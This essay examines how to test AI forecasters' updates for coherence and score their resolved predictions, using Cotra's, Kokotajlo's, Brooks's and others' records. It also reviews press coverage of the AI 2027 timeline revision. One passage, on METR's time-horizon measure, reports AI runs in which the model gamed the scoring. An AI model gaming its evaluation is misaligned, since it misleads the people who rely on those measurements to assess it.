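Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that works for any pattern of changes. The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, with uncertainty reduction, which is uncertainty at the start minus uncertainty at the end. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent person, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

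The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to p′, then

movement − reduction = (p′ − p)² − p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′) = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The average of p′ is p, so the average of the last expression is zero. The expression is positive when a credence moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away. Too much movement on average therefore means the person's credence drifts back toward 50% more than it should.

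Take a log with the entries 10%, 20%, 10% and 30%:

| Change | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.18 |

A coherent person could have produced this log, even though it records three changes of mind and ends with a less certain estimate than it started with. By the limits above, the three changes have probabilities of up to 1/2, 8/9 and 1/3, so the whole sequence could have had a probability of almost 15%.

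A single log can fail the test only if it contains far more movement than this. For a credence that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that the chance of total movement above 1.64 is at most 5%. Reaching that total would take 164 changes of ten points each. A single log can never fail for having too little movement, because a coherent person may have received evidence in very small steps.

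With many logs, the excesses can be averaged and compared with zero using a standard statistical test. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when total movement is at least 3. A p(doom) that changes by ten points every quarter would take 75 years to reach that total. Short-term questions reach it much faster. One that starts at 50% and resolves produces movement of 0.25 on average, so about twelve should be enough, provided they don't all depend on the same news.

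### What forecasters' records show

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty warranted, and 64% of the forecasters had positive excess movement. Excess movement also appears to be a lasting trait, since its correlation between the first and second halves of a year was 0.71 among people who forecast more often than average.

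Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the excess movement. Forecasters who believed 50% would have had to misstate it by a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to produce the same excess. But the organizers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so the result may not apply to forecasters with more at stake. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, where people risk their own money, moved only about 1% too much after the researchers removed very small trades.

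Excess movement can come from overreacting to new evidence or from giving too little weight to what one already knew. Underreaction produces too little movement. The same person can make both mistakes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone forecasting AI risk with the same habit would respond too much to each week's product announcements and too little to a major finding, and the errors could cancel out in the test.

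Mood also adds movement. At each step, random variation in the entries adds an average of twice its variance to the excess. If a person's p(doom) varies with mood by a standard deviation of five points, twelve changes will contain about 0.06 of excess movement, as much as all the movement in the log above. Augenblick and Rabin think large fluctuations in what someone really believes may deserve to count against them.

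A p(doom) can change often and still pass the test. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a credence that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.0001 of movement and the starting uncertainty is 0.25, so reaching either end takes 2,500 steps on average, or nearly five a week over ten years. With ten-point steps, the average is 25.

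Lawrence Chan replied that the evidence might not arrive in that way. If someone spreads a 50% chance of doom evenly over the next ten years and expects no warning signs, their credence will fall by about a tenth of a percentage point a week on average, or jump to 100% if doom comes. Kwa and Chan agreed that this case almost never describes a sufficiently smart person, who would notice clues along the way. But the example shows that a coherent log can drift in one direction for years.

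### Two drifts that involve no error

The first drift affects any forecast with a fixed deadline. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance of doom each year and learns nothing except whether it has happened. Their probability of doom by the end of 2050 is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

at the end of 2026, when 24 years remain. It falls to 13% at the end of 2036 and 4% at the end of 2046. Nothing reassuring has been discovered, and the person still thinks each coming year as dangerous as the last. If they had logged "doom within the next ten years" instead, every entry would have been 9.6%.

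The yearly falls are coherent because a 1% chance of a jump to 100% balances each one. But nobody will read the logs in which the jump occurred. The surviving logs will show a large reduction in uncertainty and almost no movement, so a reader who applied the test to them would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had underreacted.

The second drift affects median dates. Suppose someone thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The median wait is the number of years n for which 0.9ⁿ = 0.5, which is about 6.6. At the start of 2027, the median date is in the second half of 2033. If the milestone hasn't arrived a year later, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the median date is in the second half of 2034. The median date moves a year later with each year that passes without the milestone, even though the person's estimate of the yearly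 chance hasn't changed.

The median date can even move back by more than a year in a single year. In the invented timeline near the beginning, the modal year was 2028 and the median date was in the middle of 2032. If 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestone or other news, the median moves to about March 2033 after the first year and to about November 2034 after the second. The person has only removed the years that have passed and scaled up the remaining probabilities, but a newspaper could easily report the second change as a loss of confidence in AI.

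### Reading a run of shorter timelines

The passing of time alone pushes a median later, but many AI forecasters have moved theirs earlier. Lifland's, for example, became earlier at every recorded change from 2021 to April 2025. One possible explanation for such a run is sluggish updating, in which a person responds only partly to new evidence and adjusts the rest of the way later.

Economists' standard test is whether past revisions help to predict the next one, which they should not if the forecaster uses all the available information. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions were positively correlated with earlier revisions, so an upward change tended to be followed by another upward change. Those forecasters could have improved by making larger revisions the first time.

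The same test would show very little about whether one person's AI timeline updates were coherent. A coherent forecaster in 2021 who was unsure how fast AI would improve had to average over fast and slow futures. In a fast future, most of the later evidence would point toward earlier dates, so even a forecaster who handled all of it correctly would shorten their timeline repeatedly. Including many forecasters doesn't help much, because they were all watching the same technology.

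Evidence that seems obvious in hindsight could also have been ambiguous at the time. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people calculated that at that rate training runs would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend would have to break by then. They expected progress to slow down unless AGI arrived first. The doubling time was probably closer to six to ten months, so growth could continue for much longer. Someone who shortened their timeline after learning this was responding to new information.

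Better evidence of sluggishness would come from many separate questions that one person had forecast, such as test scores, prices and company revenues. If their upward revisions were usually followed by further upward revisions across these questions, a single surprise about AI would be a less likely explanation. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a related check, which the paper applies to the reasoning of language models. It fits a line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it:

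change = a + M × earlier belief

M should be about zero if the updates are coherent. A positive M means higher credences tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, as they would if people became more entrenched in their existing views. A negative M means the reverse.

A single log can also contain evidence of sluggishness if it includes companion forecasts. Suppose an entry gives a 20% chance of the Automated Coder by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that the next major model will stay on trend. The model stays on trend, and the author raises the 20% to 35%, citing the model. That result alone could justify at most 25% (20% divided by 80%). Either the author has also learned something else, or the first entry was too low given what they already expected. Citing a result that the author had already read when they wrote the previous entry would also be evidence of sluggishness.

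Median dates alone are not enough for these tests. The rule about averages applies to probabilities but, as the 10% example shows, not to medians. A series of average dates would obey the rule, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that even the wildest series of averages could be very likely for some coherent person. A small chance of an extremely distant date can balance almost any number of moves toward earlier dates. To judge whether a change is too large, a reader also needs to know how widely the person spread their probabilities across dates.

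In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) address this by turning each forecast distribution into the probability that the outcome will fall below a fixed threshold. For a timeline, this is the probability that the milestone will arrive before a fixed date. These probabilities must obey the rule about averages, and their total movement by the time the answer is known should average p(1 − p), where p is the first entry. At any point before then, the movement so far plus the remaining uncertainty should, on average, equal the uncertainty at the start. In the log that ended at 30%, the sum is 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.27, compared with 0.09 at the start, which gives the same excess of 0.18.

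Cotra's published timelines allow this calculation because she gave probabilities for fixed dates. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022. Movement was 0.04 and uncertainty grew by 0.10, for an excess of 0.14. But a coherent person at 15% can have up to a 43% chance of later reaching 35%, so this revision is not a sign of a mistake. Others can test a log if every entry gives the probability of arrival before the same three or four fixed dates.

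### New arguments

The proof behind the rule about averages assumes that a person knows every possible finding in advance and has worked out what each would imply. Nobody forecasts AI that way, because people think of new arguments, notice errors in old ones and change their concepts, and they cannot assign a probability to an idea they haven't had. Part of Cotra's change, for example, came from a new idea about how capable AI would have to be.

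One commenter on Kwa's post said their p(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, five-point steps taken ten times a year should settle the question in about ten years, so the commenter seemed to be updating too much. The commenter attributed the movement mainly to uncertainty about what known facts implied, not to new facts.

Carlsmith takes this objection seriously. He imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato and answers one in 10⁵⁰, then a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the limit on growth, the person should have given such a change less than one chance in a billion. But the first answer didn't come from a detailed set of probabilities, and it would be silly to defend it for the sake of consistency. He thinks the same of his own 5%. People should correct a mistaken estimate at once, even if the record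 then looks incoherent.

The rule also assumes that a person trusts their future self. Someone afraid of flying may know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate today. Likewise, someone about to join an AI company who expects social pressure to shorten their timeline should not shorten it in advance, though they should if they expect the change to come from information outsiders don't have.

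The tests still have some use despite this objection. A person can't foresee the content of a new argument, but they can notice how often new arguments have changed their estimate and in which direction. If five rounds of reflection in a row have raised their p(doom), they have some reason to expect the sixth to raise it too, and so to raise it now. A log could mark each change as a response to new evidence or a rethinking of old evidence. The person keeping it could then run the movement test on only the responses to new evidence, and check separately whether rethinking keeps moving the estimate in the same direction.

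## Scoring the entries that come due

Unlike coherence, accuracy can't be tested until some of the forecasts come due. In a log about AI risk, the ones that do are nearly always the companion forecasts, about test scores, company revenues and the tasks AI systems can do by a given date.

### Calibration, the Brier score and ranges

The simplest test is a calibration table. The scorer groups forecasts by stated probability and works out how often the events in each group happened. A person who gave 80% to each of twenty events should see about sixteen of them happen. If only twelve do, the person was probably overconfident.

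A table like this doesn't show whether someone can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a person who gives every one of them 30% is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone guess which ones will happen. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell events apart. The scorer squares the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then averages the squares. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

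Exaggerating doesn't pay under this score. If someone believes an event has probability p but writes down r, their expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by writing 70% and 0.25 by writing 90%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Predictions Ranking Methodology* credits the general theory to a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery.

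For a quantity such as revenue, the forecaster can give a range, and the scorer counts how many ranges contain the answer. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers to try this. Half of his questionnaire's roughly 30 questions ask for the probability of an event, and the other half ask for a range that the reader is 90% sure contains the answer. Readers who leave an email address get a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

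Carlini's motive was a suspicion that people were overconfident. Many people he spoke to had very confident opinions about the future of AI, and he thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier, and "completely wrong". Scoring the ranges is a way to test this impression. If someone gives fifteen ranges at 90% confidence, thirteen or fourteen should contain the answer. If only eight do, that person was far too confident.

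Counting hits alone rewards very wide ranges, so a better score also penalizes width. One standard penalty is the width of the range plus a multiple of how far the answer fell outside it. For a range meant to hold 60% of the probability, the multiple is five (two divided by 0.4, the probability left outside the range).

### Forecasts for 2025

Ajeya Cotra entered her 2025 forecasts in the AI Digest survey on December 13, 2024. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week after her entry, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to about 24%.

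Her revenue forecast was further off, at $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. The forecast amounted to 3.8 times the survey's 2024 figure of about $4.5 billion. A friend of hers thought the true 2024 figure was about $6.4 billion. If so, the same multiple would have given about $24 billion, and the low starting figure may explain roughly half of the gap.

She still came third in the survey, according to Epoch AI. A ranking compares forecasters who faced the same questions, and nearly everyone underestimated revenue. The AI Futures Project counts 413 participants and Epoch AI counts 421. The table gives the participants' median forecasts.

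| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
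| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right on benchmarks, much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. "Mostly right" is fair for the five benchmarks together, because some forecasts were too high and others too low, but it is generous for Cybench, where the median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Some respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

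Even a benchmark score can be disputed. The RE-Bench outcome comes from testing Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, in which case the forecasts were too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of

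(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than saying 50% three times. Most of the penalty comes from the 30%. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent truly new weapons, but OpenAI's criteria also counted meaningful help to people with basic training. The fourth area was persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score that question at all.

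Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Those with shorter timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of the ability to do real work. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize, as two people who disagree mainly about how strong that evidence is, so a year of benchmark results could not settle their dispute.

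A fair ranking has to account for when people forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 people entered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. The later group could see, for example, that the score on FrontierMath had already reached 24%. Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among those who entered before the announcement. Cotra also entered before the announcement, which makes her third place more impressive.

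### Cotra's time horizon forecast for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. The longest horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she went higher in case the trend had sped up.

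By early March she thought 24 hours was much too low. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she guessed that AI agents would reach more than 100 hours by December. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so reaching 24 would take only one doubling in ten months, while reaching 100 would take about three, or one every three and a third months.

Her January entry also gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, so a reader can see how large the surprise would be. A calibrated forecaster should see one outcome in five land above the 80th percentile, but 100 hours is a long way above it. Measured in doublings, her range was 1.4 wide and 100 hours would lie 1.3 above the top. Using the penalty for ranges described earlier, that costs

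1.4 + 5 × 1.3 ≈ 8

A range from 10 to 120 hours would have had a penalty of 3.6, for its width only. But if the answer had been 24 hours, the wider range would still have had a penalty of 3.6, and hers would have had a penalty of 1.4.

The correct answer may be impossible to determine. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests included only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could build enough harder tasks to measure the best models through the end of the year. The figure also depends on what counts as success. According to AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks public AI forecasts, METR gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of 5.7 hours under its standard method, but more than twice that, 13 hours, if runs in which the model gamed the scoring count as successes.

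Cotra's median for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, was 169. The index stood at 154 in January and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast extended the trend. In August Lifland and colleagues put the index at 161, about two points below the trend. Judged on the index alone, she seems to have slightly overestimated AI progress, while the time horizon suggests she greatly underestimated it.

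### Ten tasks at 80% and 20%

In January, Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. She reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence in mid-August.

| Area | Task at 80% | August status | Task at 20% | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
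| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Disputed |

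In her review, she calls a task "falsified" once AI has done it. For the tasks at 80%, that means the forecast event happened, so a reader could easily count them as misses by mistake.

Suppose the scorer counts three of the 80% tasks as met (Pokémon, the visual novel and the Olympiad problem) and none of the 20% tasks. The interim Brier score is

(3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16

A perfectly calibrated forecaster using these probabilities would also average 0.16, since 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. For ten forecasts, the score is 0.04 plus 0.06 for every surprise, meaning an 80% event that doesn't happen or a 20% event that does. Ten such forecasts should produce two surprises on average, and these produced two, the birthday party and the video.

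The mathematics paper could be a third. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra at first thought this met her forecast, but several people then told her that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She had been thinking mostly about the mathematics when she made the forecast, so she concluded that AI had met it "in spirit". If it counts, her score rises to 0.22.

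Counting it as met also makes her calibration look better. One of the five 20% events would then have happened, which is exactly 20%. The Brier score gets worse anyway because it rewards a forecaster for separating the events that happen from those that don't. A standard formula, which Calibration Ledger gives in its glossary, splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + unpredictability

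Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the rate at which its events happened. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's rate and the overall rate. Unpredictability is the overall rate times one minus that rate. Without the mathematics paper, the parts are 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.16, and with it they are 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Her calibration error halves, but her separation falls by more than half.

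The birthday party item affects the score as much as the paper does. Cotra did much of the grading with two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organized such a party without anyone documenting it, and Sol rated it unlikely. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer but called the item unclear. Counting the party as met and the paper as unmet gives a score of 0.10. Counting both as met gives 0.16 again. Depending on these two judgment calls, the score ranges from 0.10 to 0.22.

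Ten forecasts would be too few even if everyone agreed on the outcomes. If the events were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or more wrong about 32% of the time. About 12% of the time they would get four or more wrong and score at least 0.28, which is worse than the score for saying 50% to everything. An overconfident forecaster who was right on only 60% of these calls would still score 0.16 or better about one time in six. It takes around 64 independent forecasts to tell 80% accuracy from 70% with reasonable confidence, which is more than six years of lists like this one. It would probably take longer in practice, because a single strong model can complete several of the tasks at once.

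The forecasts also run until December 31, 2026, so the number of tasks AI has completed can still rise but can't fall. The four-minute video looked on track in August, and if AI manages it by the deadline, the score falls by 0.06. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical manuscripts said to solve hundreds of open questions. Such solutions would strengthen the case that AI can do the mathematics, but the argument was about who writes the paper.

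An interim score should account for the time elapsed. Cotra's review came about 60% of the way from her January entry to the deadline. If a task's chance of being achieved stayed the same from day to day, an 80% chance by the end of the year would mean about 62% by the review, and a 20% chance about 13%. On that assumption, she should have expected roughly three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones to be achieved, which is close to what she found. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her judgment is consistent with this result if she expected most of the progress late in the year, perhaps because she thought the models would keep improving.

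She did not mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research. One reason was that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are unusually easy for AI.

### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* describes a single path in detail, without a probability for each step, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it. Its authors instead estimate how fast real events are progressing compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

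The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at roughly 65% of what the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Software benchmark scores were well behind, with a best score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, when the scenario predicted 85%.

The 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging across categories. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the authors did not want it to dominate because they consider it less central to the pace of progress. Their reason is sensible and they published all the figures, but critics and admirers could still each quote the one that suits them.

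It can also be unclear what the prediction was. The authors had published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model implied. The corrected curve is better evidence about the model, but the erroneous graph is the right standard for judging what the authors told the public.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. AI progress may have been catching up with the scenario, but the list of metrics had also changed. They had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slower than predicted, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They left out the leading Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data. They also split their estimate of how much AI speeds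 up research into a public and an internal figure. Working out how much of the rise came from AI progress would require scoring both dates on the same metrics.

Their largest error was about public concern, as measured by a poll. The authors wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. A commenter replied that he trusted the poll more than their impressions, because people who follow AI mostly hear from others who do. One author agreed that readers should trust the poll if they knew nothing else. He added that public awareness doesn't speed up or slow down AI progress, so perhaps it shouldn't have been in the calculation.

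Kokotajlo used the grade in his next forecast. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He therefore moved his forecast one month earlier.

### A skeptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a skeptic, has the longest-running record here. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has never changed their wording. In his eighth review, he judged that the predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic".

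Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year, without a probability. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year. Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He was right, but the prediction would have scored the same had the share been 29%. He admits that 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic", an error his scoring doesn't count.

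In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks (2026) stopped using his long tables and judged seven predictions before they came due. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. He made this test harder for himself by agreeing to count services in which remote staff can intervene. He still expected to be right, because Waymo, the leading service, was aiming for ten cities in 2026.

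Elsewhere, Brooks benefits from a stricter definition. In his table, he predicts that no driverless taxi will serve arbitrary pickup points in a major US city before 2032. To most passengers, Waymo already offers this. Brooks has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what companies had promised. His main example is that people still help Waymo's cars. There is a good case for that reading, but a less sympathetic grader would probably mark him wrong.

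Brooks's summary can also make his predictions look more accurate than his details do. He introduces two rulings on spaceflight by saying that unexpected events guarantee he was correct. One ruling concerns regular suborbital tourist flights, which he had expected by 2026. But Blue Origin, the only company that might have offered them, paused its program for two years, and Brooks concedes further down that he was too optimistic.

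### Choosing the questions and marking the answers

People choose which questions go into their own logs, and this choice can change a score as much as skill does. Cotra's January entry included four unlikely events: 10% for the near-full automation of AI research in 2026, 5% for AI that surpasses the top human expert in every field, 2.5% for AI that could survive without people, and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. If none of them happens, adding them to her ten tasks lowers her interim Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.115. She had good reasons to include them, but anyone could improve a Brier score by adding a few dozen events that almost certainly won't happen.

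Choosing to predict unlikely events can make a good forecaster look poor. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions for the following year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 so far. Its authors say they prefer bold predictions about unusual events, so their record shouldn't be compared with a coin flip. But they gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be good if they had thought each event 40% likely, but poor if they had thought each 90% likely.

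Self-grading does the most damage when it awards partial hits. They made up five of the ten grades for the latest year. If every partial hit counted as a full one, the overall rate would rise from 48% to 67%. The report advises readers to be suspicious of partial grades and gives a reason for each, so that others can object.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil's scoring of his own predictions is a cautionary case. He has given his score as 102 correct out of 108 and as 127 out of 147. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that volunteers rated his predictions true or weakly true in 42% of their verdicts. A critic quoted in *Kurzweil's predictions* found nearly every ambiguous clause interpreted in Kurzweil's favor, and could not tell whether this was spin, hindsight bias or a difference between what he wrote and what he meant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a skeptic, also grades himself. In *Six or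 seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct.

Handing the job to someone else removes the author's interest in the verdict. Lifland, who decided the outcomes of the 2025 survey and chose how to score it, kept his own name off the leaderboard for this reason. Outside graders have to make judgment calls as well, though, and they disagree with one another. In a separate group of volunteers that *Assessing Kurzweil* describes, only 30% of verdicts were favorable, and the programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gives Kurzweil 7%. (The graders may not all have used the same predictions.)

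Outsiders also have to decide what counts as a prediction. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The grader picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 fully correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous and seven wrong. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (common knowledge) to 5 (something no trend pointed to), which makes it harder to earn credit for safe guesses. But one of the claims was "the hype is building", and the grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also had the AI model o3-mini grade the claims for 2022 and 2023, and its marks for correctness differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

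Jessica Taylor reviews other people's AI forecasts every year. Most of the forecasts about 2025 in her *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI, but she notes that people who expect impressive progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions about it. Her verdicts are mostly true or false, which loses information when the forecaster gave a probability. For example, she marked as "False" one person's 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. Under a Brier score, the penalty would be 0.36 for that forecast and 0.81 for a 90% forecast.

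AI Prophecy Index has the same weakness. It covers 56 predictions by Cotra and two other forecasters. Its hit rate compares confirmed claims with incorrect ones and ignores how confident the forecaster was. If Cotra were perfectly calibrated, about a fifth of her 80% forecasts would count against her. The site's grades are AI-assisted, and some are lenient. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that major technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The site marks this as confirmed based mainly on the total cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

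Archiving is the part of scoring that outsiders do best. AI Forecast Ledger saves a copy of every news item it cites, links it to the relevant forecasts and keeps these items separate from its grades. An independent copy is useful even when the author is honest. For example, in the January version of Cotra's list on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI had to match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*. The version in her August review specifies a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is an easier standard. AI agents were well short of both standards, so the difference did not affect her score, but it could have in a closer case.

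Graders can't score a claim until there is evidence for or against it. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that predictions about benchmarks and revenue get rigorous grades, but nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes wrong.

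## What visible revision costs the person who revises

Readers judge a forecaster when a forecast changes as well as when it comes due, and a dated public log shows them every change. Members of the AI Futures Project found this out in the winter of 2025–26, after they moved their forecast dates later.

### The postponement

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. He added that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. His own forecast was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. That was at most about half a year later than the date he had given in August.

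In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated the post as settling the argument. He had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out. Now he wrote that the United States had built its policy and much of its economy around a myth, and that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled.

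Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. That was roughly fair, since a median of 2030 puts the chance of arrival before 2030 at a little under 50%. But Kokotajlo's revision didn't rule out AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029, because he still gave some probability to its arriving by then. Marcus had other reasons for ruling that out.

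The revision also became a joke. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* listed it first and quoted the reaction of OpenAI employee Roon, "bro what." The second item made fun of people, including Krishnan and Marcus, who took lengthening timelines to mean that AGI was far away. It pointed out that a "short" timeline used to mean decades, but some people now called a single decade long.

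In an earlier forum exchange about his lengthening timelines, Kokotajlo also had to answer a reader who asked whether *AI 2027* had reflected his real opinions when he published it. He replied that the draft was complete in December, four months before publication, and that the rest of the time went on editing. He has more than his word to support this, because his dated entries show that his median did not move to 2028 until February 2025.

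### How two and a half years became seven

On December 31, 2025, the group released a new model of AI timelines, with a website where visitors could try their own assumptions. Several newspapers covered it in January.

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* correctly described 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely for AI to automate coding. It then compared that year with the new model's dates of the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) gave similar dates and described the group as "backpedaling". The business magazine *Inc.* went furthest, reporting in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario has two endings, and AI kills nearly everyone in only one of them, in 2030.

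On January 27, 2026, the AI Futures Project published a correction describing three kinds of mistakes in press coverage. Some outlets had implied that the authors were confident of 2027. Some had compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median parameters. Some had presented the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's parameters. The group said that the *Daily Mirror* and *The Guardian* had both made all three mistakes, the latter in its article "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

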